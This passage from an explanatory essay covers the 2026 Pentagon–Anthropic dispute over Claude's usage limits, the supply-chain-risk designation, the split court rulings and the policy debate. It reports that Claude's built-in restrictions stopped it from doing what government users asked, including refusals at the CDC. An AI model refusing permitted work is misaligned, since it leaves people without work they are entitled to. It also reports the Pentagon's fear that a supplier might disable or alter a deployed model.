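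The Pentagon denied wanting to use AI in the ways Anthropic feared. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. The clause was still much wider than that assurance. Under Directive 3000.09, using Claude in an autonomous weapon could be lawful.

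### The supply-chain designation

On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, treating it as a danger to national security. He might instead treat it as essential to national security and use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits.

Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving the Pentagon up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced the designation and said no military contractor or supplier could do any business with Anthropic. He signed the formal designation on 3 March under two statutes.

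Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic, gave the Pentagon's reasons in a four-page memo. He wrote that the company might disable or alter Claude during a military operation, had demanded a role in approving operations, and had become "increasingly hostile" through the press. He also complained that its leaders had questioned the use of Claude during active operations. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) cites reports that the military used Claude in the January raid that captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, and that Anthropic then asked about its use.

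Anthropic replied that it cannot access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, and that the Pentagon tests each new version first. Amodei had also confirmed that the company did not object to the operation in question. As for the approval role, Michael later explained that Anthropic had offered to consider exceptions to its two limits if the Pentagon called to ask for one. Having to call would be a poor arrangement in an emergency, but everyday operations would not have required it. During the lawsuit, the government stopped arguing that Anthropic might interfere during an operation and argued instead that it could tamper with a future version of the model.

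### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March, because challenges under one of the statutes go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. The San Francisco case went to Lin, the judge in the Workday case. A month after her ruling, the D.C. Circuit reached nearly the opposite result in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

| | San Francisco, 27 August | Washington, 25 September |
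|---|---|---|
| Whom the statute covers | "An adversary" who might sabotage a system | "Any person" who might sabotage or otherwise manipulate one |
| Was Anthropic a supply chain risk? | No | The Pentagon had ample support for concluding so |
| Why did the government act? | To punish public criticism | Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Did Anthropic get a fair process? | No | Yes |
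| Result | Designation and wider bans unlawful | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

The statutes' different wording explains part of the disagreement. A supplier that trains its model to refuse certain tasks is hardly an adversary, but it might count as a person who manipulates how a product works. The Washington majority noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Lin had considered refusals at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and found that the agency was using the ordinary commercial version and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem.

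The statutes do not explain why the courts disagreed about free speech. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes the majority's point that the Pentagon had tolerated Anthropic's advocacy for years and acted only when the talks failed. Lin relied on Michael's memo, which listed the company's public statements as a reason the risk had grown. She also cited an email Michael sent Amodei the day after the designation, saying they were "very close" to a deal. The majority's timeline is a good reason to think the contract mattered, but it does not explain why Michael would want a deal with a company he had just called an unacceptable threat.

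The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, concluded that the statute did not authorise the designation. At the hearing in May, she had called it a "spectacular overreach", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to a different kind of threat.

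On 13 October, Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case (Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). In its petition, Anthropic warns that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that a rehearing was likely.

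For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work contractors do for it. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Judge Lin blocked the government-wide ban and the order that stopped military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. Her ruling does not require the Pentagon to buy anything from the company.

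### Should a supplier set limits on war?

Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Voters cannot remove a company's chief executive as they can a president, and another supplier might use the same power to impose worse values than Anthropic's. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that commanders face uncertainty if a supplier they depend on keeps control over lawful uses of its product.

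This is a strong argument against letting a supplier approve operations as they happen, but a weaker one against fixed limits that the Pentagon can read before it signs. Anthropic accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions, and it offered to help move the work to another company. Lin agreed that the Pentagon was free to choose a different supplier, but that freedom does not by itself justify punishing Anthropic for refusing.

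The other reply to the claim that Anthropic was usurping policy is that no statute had set that policy. In April the Congressional Research Service observed that Congress had not legislated on the Pentagon's use of AI models. Existing law restricts some surveillance, but agencies can often buy location records and other personal data from companies, and AI could combine them into detailed profiles of millions of people. On autonomous weapons, the main American rule is the Pentagon's own directive. Removing Anthropic's limits therefore left the decision to the Pentagon, which wanted them removed, rather than to Congress.

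Still, contracts are a poor way to set such limits. The parties negotiate them in private, and a civilian injured by a weapon or an American watched by an agency would ordinarily have no right to enforce them. Hegseth told Anthropic that many other suppliers had never raised the same concerns. Since then, NSPM-11 has required agencies to prevent suppliers from blocking or disabling AI that the armed forces depend on, so the next company may be less able to refuse.
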